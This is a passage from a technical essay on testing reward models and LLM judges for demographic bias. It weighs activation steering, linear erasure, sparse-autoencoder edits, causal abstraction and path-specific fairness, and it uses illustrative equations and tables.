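Erasing a direction before the reward head closes the average gap by construction on the texts used to find that direction, so results on new texts are stronger evidence. Fein and colleagues found a length direction with one set of prompts, then used the edited models to choose among 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

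In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to earlier layers. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain text. They chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then set them to zero. In six reward models based on Llama, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average where the wrong response had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points where the right response did, as expected when a model can no longer use formatting as a shortcut. In one of these models, the same method also undid a bias towards polite phrases, though neither this bias nor the formatting bias is demographic.

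A demographic version would have to deal with the autoencoder's own errors. Replacing activations with their reconstructions, before removing any feature, changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the layers that Sun and colleagues used. The shifts that Demir and colleagues found in a different Skywork model were around 0.1 to 0.4 points. The errors might partly cancel between two nearly identical texts. A safer edit keeps the original activation and adds only the change,

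h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z),

where z′ is z with the chosen features set to zero.

The judges that Xu and colleagues studied write out a score from 1 to 10 and have no reward head. The irrelevant cues included a claim that most reviewers disliked the answer and a note about the author's social identity. The identity note is the closest to a demographic cue, but its negative example, "provided by an extremist", doesn't name a protected attribute. For three kinds of negative cue, subtracting the cue's own direction brought scores back close to their original level. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. A direction for a different cue had about 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching one, so the directions partly overlap.

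Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions can control the judge, and say that other tests would be needed to show how it normally reaches its scores. They also used the directions to predict which answers would lose points. A simple classifier given only the projections onto the directions scored 0.82 on three unseen benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance, while a language model given the text scored about 0.63. Such prediction requires only that the judge encode the relevant information, not that this information affect its scores.

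### Activations that no text produces

Steering and erasure can both put a network in a state that it never reaches on real text. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) divides these departures into harmless ones, which do not affect later layers, and pernicious ones, which trigger behaviour that ordinary inputs do not. Steering by 40 times the natural difference may well cause a pernicious departure.

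A modest edit can have the same problem. Take a reward model with the score

q − 0.5g − 2ag(1 − g), with g = a in ordinary text.

The last term is zero whenever g is 0 or 1, so the cue's whole effect passes through g, regardless of which text the experimenter starts from. When an affine edit holds g at 0.5, the score is q − 0.25 if a = 0 and q − 0.75 if a = 1, so the gap is still 0.5 points. Trying several values of m would reveal this.

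Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a subtler failure that they call an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation has two entries, (c, e). The entry c equals the cue a but has no effect on the score. The entry e would lower the score by its own value, but it is 0 in all ordinary text. The cue therefore has no effect on the score through this activation. An experimenter then copies the component along u = (1, 1)/√2 from a text with a = 1 into a text with a = 0. The activation moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the score drops by half a point. The score drops only because the patch turns the difference in c into a nonzero e, which never occurs in ordinary text, but the result can look like evidence that u carries the cue to the score.

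Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under it. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The dispute matters most for directions optimised to change the output, because the optimisation favours dormant entries. Subtracting averages is safer here because the entry e is 0 for both groups. The resulting direction is d = (1, 0), and patching along it does not change the output. A large enough multiple of d could still trigger dormant behaviour in later layers, so the method is safer only for patches near the natural size of d.

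### What erasure leaves and what it takes

Linear erasure can leave information in a form that no linear probe detects. For example, an entry in the activation vector might always be 0 for one group and either +1 or −1, equally often, for the other. Both groups average 0, so the difference between their means gives no direction to erase. But the entry's absolute value identifies the group perfectly, and an MLP in the next layer can compute it. Later layers may therefore rebuild the attribute from what remains after the edit.

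No such rebuilding is possible just before the reward head, because only the linear step w · h follows. The spread of scores could still differ between groups. If that entry added its value to the score, one group's responses would gain or lose a point at random. The average gap would be zero, but best-of-N sampling would favour the group with the wider spread.

Erasure can also remove too much. A direction for gender may overlap with one for reassurance, or for medical facts that depend on sex. If v is the direction of a legitimate quality, erasing u changes the score's response to v from w · v to

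w · v − (u · v)(w · u).

With w · v = 1, u · v = 0.4 and w · u = 0.5, a quality that was worth 1 point is now worth 0.8.

Several of the experiments found this kind of damage. The edit by Karvonen and Marks lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Fein and colleagues tried to make reward models prefer high stated confidence only when the answer was correct. Fully erasing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

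Sun and colleagues present an even larger loss as a reason to use autoencoders. When they subtracted d directly from the activations, average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. They blame the overlap between formatting and quality, and that may be part of it. But they subtracted the same vector from both responses, which is steering and not erasure:

(h₁ − d) − (h₂ − d) = h₁ − h₂.

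The formatting difference remained at the point of the edit, and both responses moved to unusual positions. Two of the six models began to strongly favour plain text. The comparison doesn't show that erasing d would have failed.

### Steering a reward model at natural size

A demographic test in a reward model could avoid the largest of these problems by staying within the range that real text covers. The experimenter would compute d from half of the prompt pairs and test on the other half. On texts that signal group 0, they would add αd, raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and record the raw score and D, the difference of differences, at each step. At α = 1, the average activation along d matches that of group 1. If the score has moved as far by that point as it does when the cue itself changes, a shift of normal size along d can account for the effect. If this takes α = 20, most of the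 ordinary effect must depend on something other than d.

The experimenter would repeat the test with random vectors and placebo vectors, all scaled to the length of d. They would then change the cue while holding the component along d fixed at each of several values between the two group averages, and report the remaining gap at each value.

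## Whether the internal variable found is the protected attribute

Even if steering at natural size reproduces the whole effect of a set of names on a reward model's score, this shows only that something along the direction carries the effect, not that the direction represents race. Names typical of Black and White Americans also differ in how common they are and in the family background they suggest, and a network might infer ability from any of these.

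### Four readings of one direction

Let u be the direction from the average activation for White-associated names to the average for Black-associated names. The reading for a text is u · h, its position along that direction. At least four things could make the reading differ between the two sets of names:

| What the reading might track | Test | Result if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Remove the name and signal the group in other ways, such as a plain statement | The reading moves as it did for names |
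| Name frequency | Compare common and rare names within one group, then compare the groups using equally common names | The reading moves within the group, and the gap between matched groups disappears |
| Inferred class | Compare names from one group that suggest rich and poor families, then match the groups on class | The reading moves within the group, and the gap between matched groups disappears |
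| Inferred competence | Keep the name and change the stated qualifications | The reading follows the qualifications, and names matter less when the text settles the question of ability |

The within-group comparisons are placebo pairs, because race is the same within each pair. Tripathy and Buckmann built new vectors from such pairs, whereas here the experimenter measures how far each pair moves along the original vector u.

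Matching names on class may not rule out that the internal variable u tracks class, because the network might infer race from the name and then infer class from race. Names that human readers place in the same class would then still differ in the network's own estimate of class, and the gap would remain after matching. A text with no name that mentions a poor or wealthy childhood would help, because it changes class without changing race.

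Research on human employers suggests a way to check whether the variable represents assumed competence rather than the protected attribute. In a well-known experiment, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and better résumés helped White candidates much more than Black ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) takes the experiment to suggest that employers use names as a proxy for ability. But if names were a simple proxy, better information about ability should have narrowed the gap. The same check works on a reward model, by testing whether stronger evidence of ability narrows the gap in scores.

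Even explicit words for race can be ambiguous. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested whether language models process "black" and "white" as races or as colours by copying activations from a prompt with these words into one asking the model to choose between "race" and "color". In the aligned model, the words behaved like those in a prompt about colours and unlike those in a prompt with names. Demir and colleagues' pairs attach "black" and "white" to people, which makes the colour reading less likely, but an experimenter could run the same check on those pairs.

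### A direction that passes with names and fails elsewhere

Take a reward model that scores cover letters by

r = q − 0.3z − 0.4e,

where q is quality, z is how unfamiliar the wording is, and e is 1 if the letter states that the writer is Black and 0 otherwise. The experimenter doesn't know this formula. They compute u from names, and because the Black-associated names in the sample are rarer, u picks out z. They then measure the gap for several kinds of pair, first normally and then with the reading held at 5:

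| Pair of letters | Readings along u | Score gap | Gap with the reading held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New White-associated and Black-associated names | 4 and 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "I am White" and "I am Black", no name | 4 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mainstream English and African American Language | 4 and 5.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Common and rare names, both White-associated | 4 and 5.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

The direction passes the name test perfectly, even on names that the experimenter didn't use to compute it. It doesn't transfer to the explicit statements, because the model's penalty for stating that one is Black doesn't depend on this direction. It transfers to dialect only because the dialect, like the names, is unfamiliar to this model. An experimenter who tested only names and dialect would see the two kinds of cue agree and wrongly conclude that the direction represents race. The placebo pair in the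 last row shows that this conclusion is wrong.

Holding u fixed would still be useful because it removes the gaps for names and dialect. A developer who assumed u was race would also expect this to close the gap for explicit statements, but the full 0.40-point gap would remain.

A failed transfer also doesn't prove that u is unrelated to race. A network might have a race variable that responds to names but not to dialect, because the network never learned to link the dialect to a group.

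### How far cues for the same group agree

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared demographic cues by looking only at language models' outputs. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for health, salary or legal advice that shouldn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race with a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or dialect.

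One study measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each question, compared with no cue, and then correlated these shifts across questions. On average, the correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of names for the same group and 0.84 between names and explicit labels. It was only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues for Black users.

The 0.99 is weak evidence that names set a shared race variable, because the shifts from Black-associated and White-associated names also correlated at about 0.99. Most of the shift must therefore come from adding any name at all. Some of the difference between 0.84 and 0.49 may come from format, since names and labels both appeared as a note in the model's memory, while the dialect version reworded the question itself.

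Comparing groups is more informative. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. A single variable for race with a fixed effect on the answer could not produce that on its own.

The clearest case is OLMo 2, which never answered "Black" when asked to guess the user's race from prompts in African American Language, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a cue can affect behaviour through its linguistic form even when the model makes no measurable inference about race. They caution that a model's stated guess is not direct evidence of its internal representations, so OLMo 2 could have a race variable that its guesses don't reveal.

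Van Koevering and Field probed a language model's activations for two gender cues. Their probes were 98.8% accurate at detecting phrasing associated with women, but only 71.7% accurate at detecting the gender of a sign-off name. They argue that the network encodes the name weakly and does not use it to shape its output. But they averaged the activations over all tokens, which favours phrasing because phrasing runs through the whole prompt, while a name takes up only a few tokens. Training a probe on names and testing it on phrasing would give better evidence of whether the two cues share a variable. Training one probe on both would not, since it could learn a separate signal for each.

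### An internal score for expertise

The last reading in the list, inferred competence, has been the subject of an experiment in its own right. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three models that generate text, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The result is an expertise vector, e. The expertise score of a prompt is

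E = h · e / ‖e‖,

where h is the activation at the last token of the user's description.

They then added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations. Descriptions of the user's occupation raised E more when the occupation matched the question. Demographic descriptions also changed E, but the effects differed between models. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave relatively high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

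To find out whether the vector affects the output, they added αe to the activations in a middle layer. Positive values of α made answers harder to read, by two standard readability formulas, and negative values made them simpler. Steering also changed how often the models chose to hire candidates for an IT job:

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
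| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The paper is inconsistent about its main finding. The abstract reports that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the models' representation of expertise, even where behavioural tests detect no disparity. Socioeconomic status affected both expertise scores and reading levels, so it isn't an example of hidden bias, and that claim depends on gender and race. But the caption of the main chart, which plots both measures, states, "We do not observe significant differences between gender and race demographics." The caption may refer only to reading levels, but it doesn't say so.

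The hiring experiment has the same problem. The main text says that the internal signals differ across demographic groups, while the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. There were only 111 résumés per group, and the confidence intervals for Gemma-2-2B extend more than nine points on either side of each hiring rate, so a moderate difference in hiring could have gone undetected.

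If the demographic differences in E are real, there are two links, from cue to expertise and from expertise to output. They don't add up to a chain, because each could hold for different questions:

| Type of question | Effect of the cue on E | Effect of one unit of E on the output | Effect through E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programming | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

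Both average links are positive and their product is 0.25, but the cue has no effect through E on any question. Conversely, if both links are +1 for medical questions and −1 for programming questions, each averages zero even though the effect through E is 1 on every question. A lack of average differences in E therefore doesn't prove that the chain is absent.

The strength of the steering also matters, because strong steering can give misleading results. In the question task, α was 5 in the positive direction and −5 or −10 in the negative, so Fuentes and Mueller added or subtracted at least five times the whole difference between expert and novice statements. Steering Llama-3-8B towards "novice" more than halved its hiring rate, but among ordinary résumés, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired.

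It is also uncertain whether e represents expertise. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for traits such as collaboration and adaptability, and most of them pointed in much the same direction as e. Steering Llama-3-8B towards collaboration raised its hiring rate to 100%. These vectors and e could all reflect a general favourable impression of the person.

Testing the chain requires a single experiment that combines both steps, changing the demographic cue while holding E at the value it had with the original cue on the same question.

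### What it means to implement a variable

A theory called causal abstraction makes the claim "this activation represents race" more exact. It compares the network with a simple algorithm that has named variables. For a reward model, the algorithm might have two steps:

1. Set G to 1 if anything in the text signals the penalised group, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Return q − 0.5G.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define the match using two translations. One, τ, converts the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

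τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the model on a base text but replace the activations that supposedly hold G with those from a source text. In the algorithm, they take G from the source and q from the base, then check whether its output matches the model's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two match. A reward model's output is continuous, so an experimenter would instead compare the predicted and observed changes in score.

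The algorithm predicts the effect of copying G between every pair of texts, including pairs that a search for large effects would leave out. Copying G from a letter with one Black-associated name into a letter with a different Black-associated name should not change the score. Copying it from a letter that says "I am Black" into a letter with a White-associated name should lower the score by 0.5, the same amount as copying it from a letter with a Black-associated name. The direction u in the cover-letter example would fail both tests if the two Black-associated names differed in frequency.

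G can be held in combinations of neurons rather than in whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation space. After the rotation, a few coordinates should behave like the algorithm's variable.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition suggests a further test for race, in which a story gives a character a Black-associated first name and then describes him as White. A variable for the character's race should change when the description appears, perhaps after first taking the wrong value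 from the name, while a variable for the name should stay the same.

### Many explanations can fit one network

More than one algorithm can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations.

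A search of the network found 85 parts that could compute XOR alone. These parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

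The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These counts depend on the set-up. Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values, and they judged each part of the network with everything else removed, so an explanation didn't have to account for the rest. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Their one larger example, a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

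Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If the translation from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
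3. In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption allows an unrestricted translation to work out which text an activation came from and assign it whatever value the algorithm gives that text. The third ensures that, after an intervention, the translation can find an activation that yields the predicted output. Nothing in this requires the network to have computed the variable. In the short-story example, such a translation could find a penalty on ethnicity inside Model B, which penalises unfamiliar names, as long as the two go together in every test story. (The theorem covers networks that choose among a set of answers, so it would need adapting for a continuous score.)

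In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible translations also succeeded in cases the theorem doesn't cover. On the task of choosing between two names in a sentence, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

One reply is to restrict the translation, usually to rotations. As one language model learned the name task, the fit of a rotation followed the model's accuracy much more closely than the fit of a flexible translation did. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do. Sutter and colleagues also found that the fit of a rotation was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, so even a rotation may add something that the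 network doesn't compute.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but separate implementation from explanation. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation gives real control over it. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs, which a contrived translation is unlikely to do. The evidence partly supports them. The flexible translation failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. However, it had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so holding out random texts isn't enough. For a race variable, the experimenter should hold out whole sets of names and whole kinds of cue.

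Preferring the simplest explanation helps less. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by simplicity, and they question whether one extra component is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, which it may not if it predicts and controls the network well enough. For a protected attribute, whether uniqueness matters depends on where the surviving explanations disagree. The experimenter can still conclude that the reward model uses the person's group if two algorithms both compute the group and differ only in how they combine it with quality, but not if one of them contains no variable for the group.

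### An attribute spread over many features

The candidates so far have been single variables. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) instead found a mix of neurons in three language models. They trained probes to recognise racial and ethnic groups in text, then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons that write in the directions the probes had learned. Some favoured group labels, while others favoured countries, languages, surnames or colonial history.

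The associated words also depended on whether a hospital note stated the patient's race or only implied it through language or country of origin. For Black patients, they included "African" and "black" when the note stated race, and "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when it only implied it. For White patients, notes that implied race led to words such as "Russia" and "Moscow".

Hu and colleagues reversed and amplified the activations of selected neurons. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. They conclude that the information is distributed across the network. That is plausible, but they searched only four layers and kept only neurons associated with recognisable words, so part of the remaining effect may come from other layers or from the neurons they excluded.

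Even simpler concepts may not have a single direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered the model.

With a distributed attribute, "the route" can mean several things. Imagine a reward model with three features, for an explicit group label, region of origin and social class. Each lowers the score independently, and three cues activate them to different degrees:

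| Cue | Points lost through the label | Points lost through region | Points lost through class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| First name | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Birthplace | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All three cues lower the score by 0.4 points, so a test of scores alone would suggest one consistent penalty. If "the route through race" means the label feature, that route mediates all of the effect of a statement, a quarter of the effect of a name and none of the effect of a birthplace.

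The phrase could instead mean the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, closes the gap for every cue. Here that set is all three. But the class feature also responds when a White applicant mentions growing up poor, so the set represents more than race. Adding features also makes the intervention more like swapping the text itself.

A third option is to report the whole table, with one row for each cue, instead of choosing a single route. The rows can be summed only because the features in this example act independently. If they interacted, the experimenter would also have to patch them jointly.

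## Which routes through a protected attribute are wrong

Even if an experimenter measures how much a first name lowers the score through each feature inside a reward model, those measurements don't show which deductions are unfair. That depends on what the score is for and in which ways we are willing to let a person's group influence it.

### Allowed and disallowed paths

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along disallowed causal paths. In one of their examples, an agency hires construction workers. In a slightly simplified version of their graph, gender can affect the decision in three ways:

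- gender → decision
- gender → number of children → decision
- gender → strength test → decision

They disallow the first two paths and allow the third, because construction work requires strength. For an accounting job, the third path would be wrong too, even though the graph is the same.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. They define a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different along the disallowed paths only. Counterfactual fairness counts the attribute's effect along every path.

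Here is an example with made-up equations, where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

- children = A + U₁
- strength = 7 − 2A + U₂
- score = strength − 0.5 × children − 0.3A

A woman with two children and a strength result of 6 scores 4.7. Setting A to 0 along the disallowed paths removes the 0.3 penalty and lowers the number of children to one but leaves her strength at 6, so her score rises to 5.5. Setting A to 0 everywhere also raises her strength to 8 and her score to 7.5. So 0.8 points of the total 2.8-point gap are unfair by this definition.

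### Proxies and resolving variables

Judging every path separately is tedious, so Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley:

- gender → admission
- gender → department choice → admission

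Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, but women applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate. If department choice is a resolving variable, meaning that gender's influence through it is accepted as nondiscriminatory, only the direct path from gender to admission can be discriminatory.

Chiappa and Gillam state that the path through department choice is not unfair. But if staff had steered women towards the departments with the fewest places, the path should be judged unfair, even though the admissions figures could be identical. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes labels of fair and unfair paths as deliberate judgement calls. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even once someone has chosen the labels, no criterion based only on the observed data can in general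 determine whether a predictor discriminates along an unresolved path.

A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a name. Suppose employers interview people with certain names less often, which costs them two years of work experience on average:

- name → score
- name → experience → score

Let P be 1 for such a name, and let the score be 0.5 × experience + λP. Having the name changes the score by λ − 1. A model that doesn't use names has λ = 0, so the name still lowers the score by one point through lost experience. With λ = 1, the two paths cancel and the name has no overall effect. The model that meets Kilbertus and colleagues' condition therefore has a direct route from the name to the score. Testing this model with a word swap, which holds experience fixed, would show a one-point bias in favour of the name.

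### Paths that share a step

An allowed path and a disallowed one can run through the same variable before they separate. A scholarship fund might accept the first of these paths but not the second:

- group → schooling → knowledge → score
- group → schooling → dialect → score

To measure the second path alone, we would need to combine the knowledge a person gained from one kind of schooling with the dialect they would have had after another, but no one can go through both.

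Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that an effect along chosen paths is not identified if a chosen path reaches a variable that leads to the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. We can't isolate AZT's effect with antibiotics kept as they would have been without the drug, because the pneumonia would need to have its with-drug value on one path and its without-drug value on the other. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. We can isolate AZT's effect with painkillers kept as they would have been without the drug, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

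Researchers could not identify the effect even if they ran every possible controlled experiment on the variables in the graph. Unmeasured common causes can also prevent identification. In that case, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing factor, calculating bounds, or estimating a broader effect that includes additional paths. The broader effect bounds the unfair one only if the additional paths don't have an effect in the opposite direction.

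*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows how to compute path-specific counterfactuals when the equations are known. The first pass computes every variable with the attribute set to one value. The second pass sets the attribute to the other value and recomputes each variable, using second-pass inputs along the chosen paths and first-pass inputs everywhere else. Both passes use the same background factors.

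A reward model meets these requirements because its weights supply the equations and the input text fixes everything else. The experimenter can run the model once with each cue, then give one component the activation from the first run and another component the activation from the second. This technique, called path patching, lets a shared variable have both values at once.

The method examines only what happens between the text and the score, so it can't determine how much of a writer's dialect came from schooling, or what they would have written after a different education.

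### A medical answer that should depend on sex

A good answer to a question about sudden pain in the lower abdomen mentions complications of pregnancy if the person asking is a woman of childbearing age, but not if the person is a man. A reward model should therefore use the person's sex when it scores the answer, but it could also use that information badly.

Take a model with a variable g that is 1 for women. It feeds two later variables: p, which indicates that pregnancy is possible, and n, which indicates that the user needs simple language. Suppose the score is

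q + 0.8pm − 0.5nt,

where q is quality, m is 1 if the answer mentions pregnancy, and t is 1 if it uses technical terms. Compare an answer that does both with one that does neither. The table gives the change in the first answer's lead when "man" becomes "woman" in the prompt:

| Variable held at its value for a man | Change in the lead |
|---|---|
| None | +0.3 |
| p | −0.5 |
| n | +0.8 |
| g | 0 |

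A test of scores alone would show a small, apparently sensible preference and miss the half-point penalty for speaking to a woman in technical terms. Erasing g would remove that penalty, but it would also remove the reason to warn women about pregnancy. Blocking only the path through n would be better.

Fairness tests have mostly ignored cases where groups should receive different answers. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. It also introduced eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, in which half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half don't. Some questions concern facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. Others depend on values, such as which of two stereotyped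 assumptions is more harmful.

They used two measures. Let A be the number of questions where the model correctly picks out a group, N the number of questions that call for a distinction, and F the number where it picks out a group but should have treated both alike. Then

difference awareness = A / N and contextual awareness = A / (A + F).

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on the first measure. A model that always picks out a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first measure but 0.5 on the second.

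Wang and colleagues tested ten text-generating models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were nearly perfect on two existing fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Given these instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

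This is good evidence that removing every group difference has a downside. It is less useful for deciding individual cases, because half the benchmarks rest on disputable values and none covers medicine. The models also generate text and have no reward head.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Asking text-generating models to decide whether group membership mattered before answering gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also looked for neurons linked to the principles of difference and equality. Switching off the difference neurons lowered difference awareness by 17% on average, and switching off the equality neurons lowered correct equal treatment by 35%. But they found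 these neurons by changing a label in the prompt that named the principle to apply, so the neurons may encode the label and not a general understanding of when groups differ.

### Cooking advice that should not depend on race

The possibility of pregnancy can make a person's sex relevant to an answer, but a request for cooking instructions gives no similar reason to consider race. If changing "white" to "black" in such a prompt changes the gap between two answers' scores, nothing in the task justifies the change. Demir and colleagues chose their prompt pairs with this in mind. For these prompts, a swap test is enough to show that the reward model is using race wrongly, and internal evidence is mainly useful for fixing the problem.

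Using race to guess which dishes a user likes would give users who don't want a particular cuisine an answer based on a stereotype. Race may give some information about these preferences on average, but users who want a particular cuisine can ask for it.

If the swap instead moves every answer's score by the same amount, the route is unfair only where developers compare scores across prompts.

### A dialect penalty that never involves race

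Suppose a reward model has an internal variable for formality, and features of African American Language lower that variable and therefore the score. The model does not use a representation of race here, so patching or erasing a race direction would not change the score. An auditor who looked only for a route through race would clear the model, although speakers of the dialect would still receive lower scores.

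Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting positions. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute unless a resolving variable justifies it, and so needs a reason to accept formality as a resolving variable. Someone who holds the benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, and so needs a reason to treat dialect as a proxy before objecting to a path through it.

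The sceptic's position seems better for an audit, because it requires the developer to explain what formality contributes. The developer has a good explanation if the user wants a cover letter, but hardly any if the user wants a message to a friend. Even for a cover letter, the variable has to measure formality rather than distance from mainstream English. An experimenter could test this by collecting letters in mainstream English and African American Language that readers familiar with each dialect rate as equally formal. If the internal variable is still lower for the letters in African American Language, the developer can't defend the whole penalty as a preference for formal writing.

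The accuracy loss that Mire and colleagues measured on dialect would matter to speakers of the dialect even if race played no part inside the models. A developer might reply that the model treats everyone's informal writing alike and doesn't use race. That is relevant to the developer's motives, but it doesn't make the scores any more useful to these speakers.

Risk scores in criminal justice raise a similar problem. COMPAS, which US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, doesn't take race as an input. Nabi and Shpitser approximated it from public records and estimated that a white defendant's odds of a high score would be 2.1 times as high if he were Black, not counting any effect through prior convictions. They had no access to COMPAS itself, and this "direct" effect can include effects through other features linked to race, such as family history. Still, their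 estimate is a reason not to treat the absence of a race variable as proof of fairness.

### Using the group to correct another bias

A model that uses race or a name may be offsetting an unfair influence elsewhere, as in the example about lost work experience. Nabi and Shpitser tested a related idea by predicting which defendants in the same records would reoffend. An unrestricted model was 67.8% accurate, and dropping race lowered this to 64.0%. A model that kept race but limited race's direct effect to nearly zero was 66.4% accurate.

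The strongest reason for doubt is that a correction based on a group average can be wrong for individuals. An applicant who never lost an interview because of their name would also get the extra point. But ignoring names would leave the other applicants with an undeserved penalty, so neither policy is right for everyone.

Developers might also call any group preference a correction, and internal tests can check only part of that claim. In the example, the tests can measure the one-point bonus for the name and the half point for each year of experience. They can't show that applicants lost two years of experience because of their name, since that happened in the labour market. If applicants lost only one year, half of the bonus would be unjustified.

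### How this compares with discrimination law

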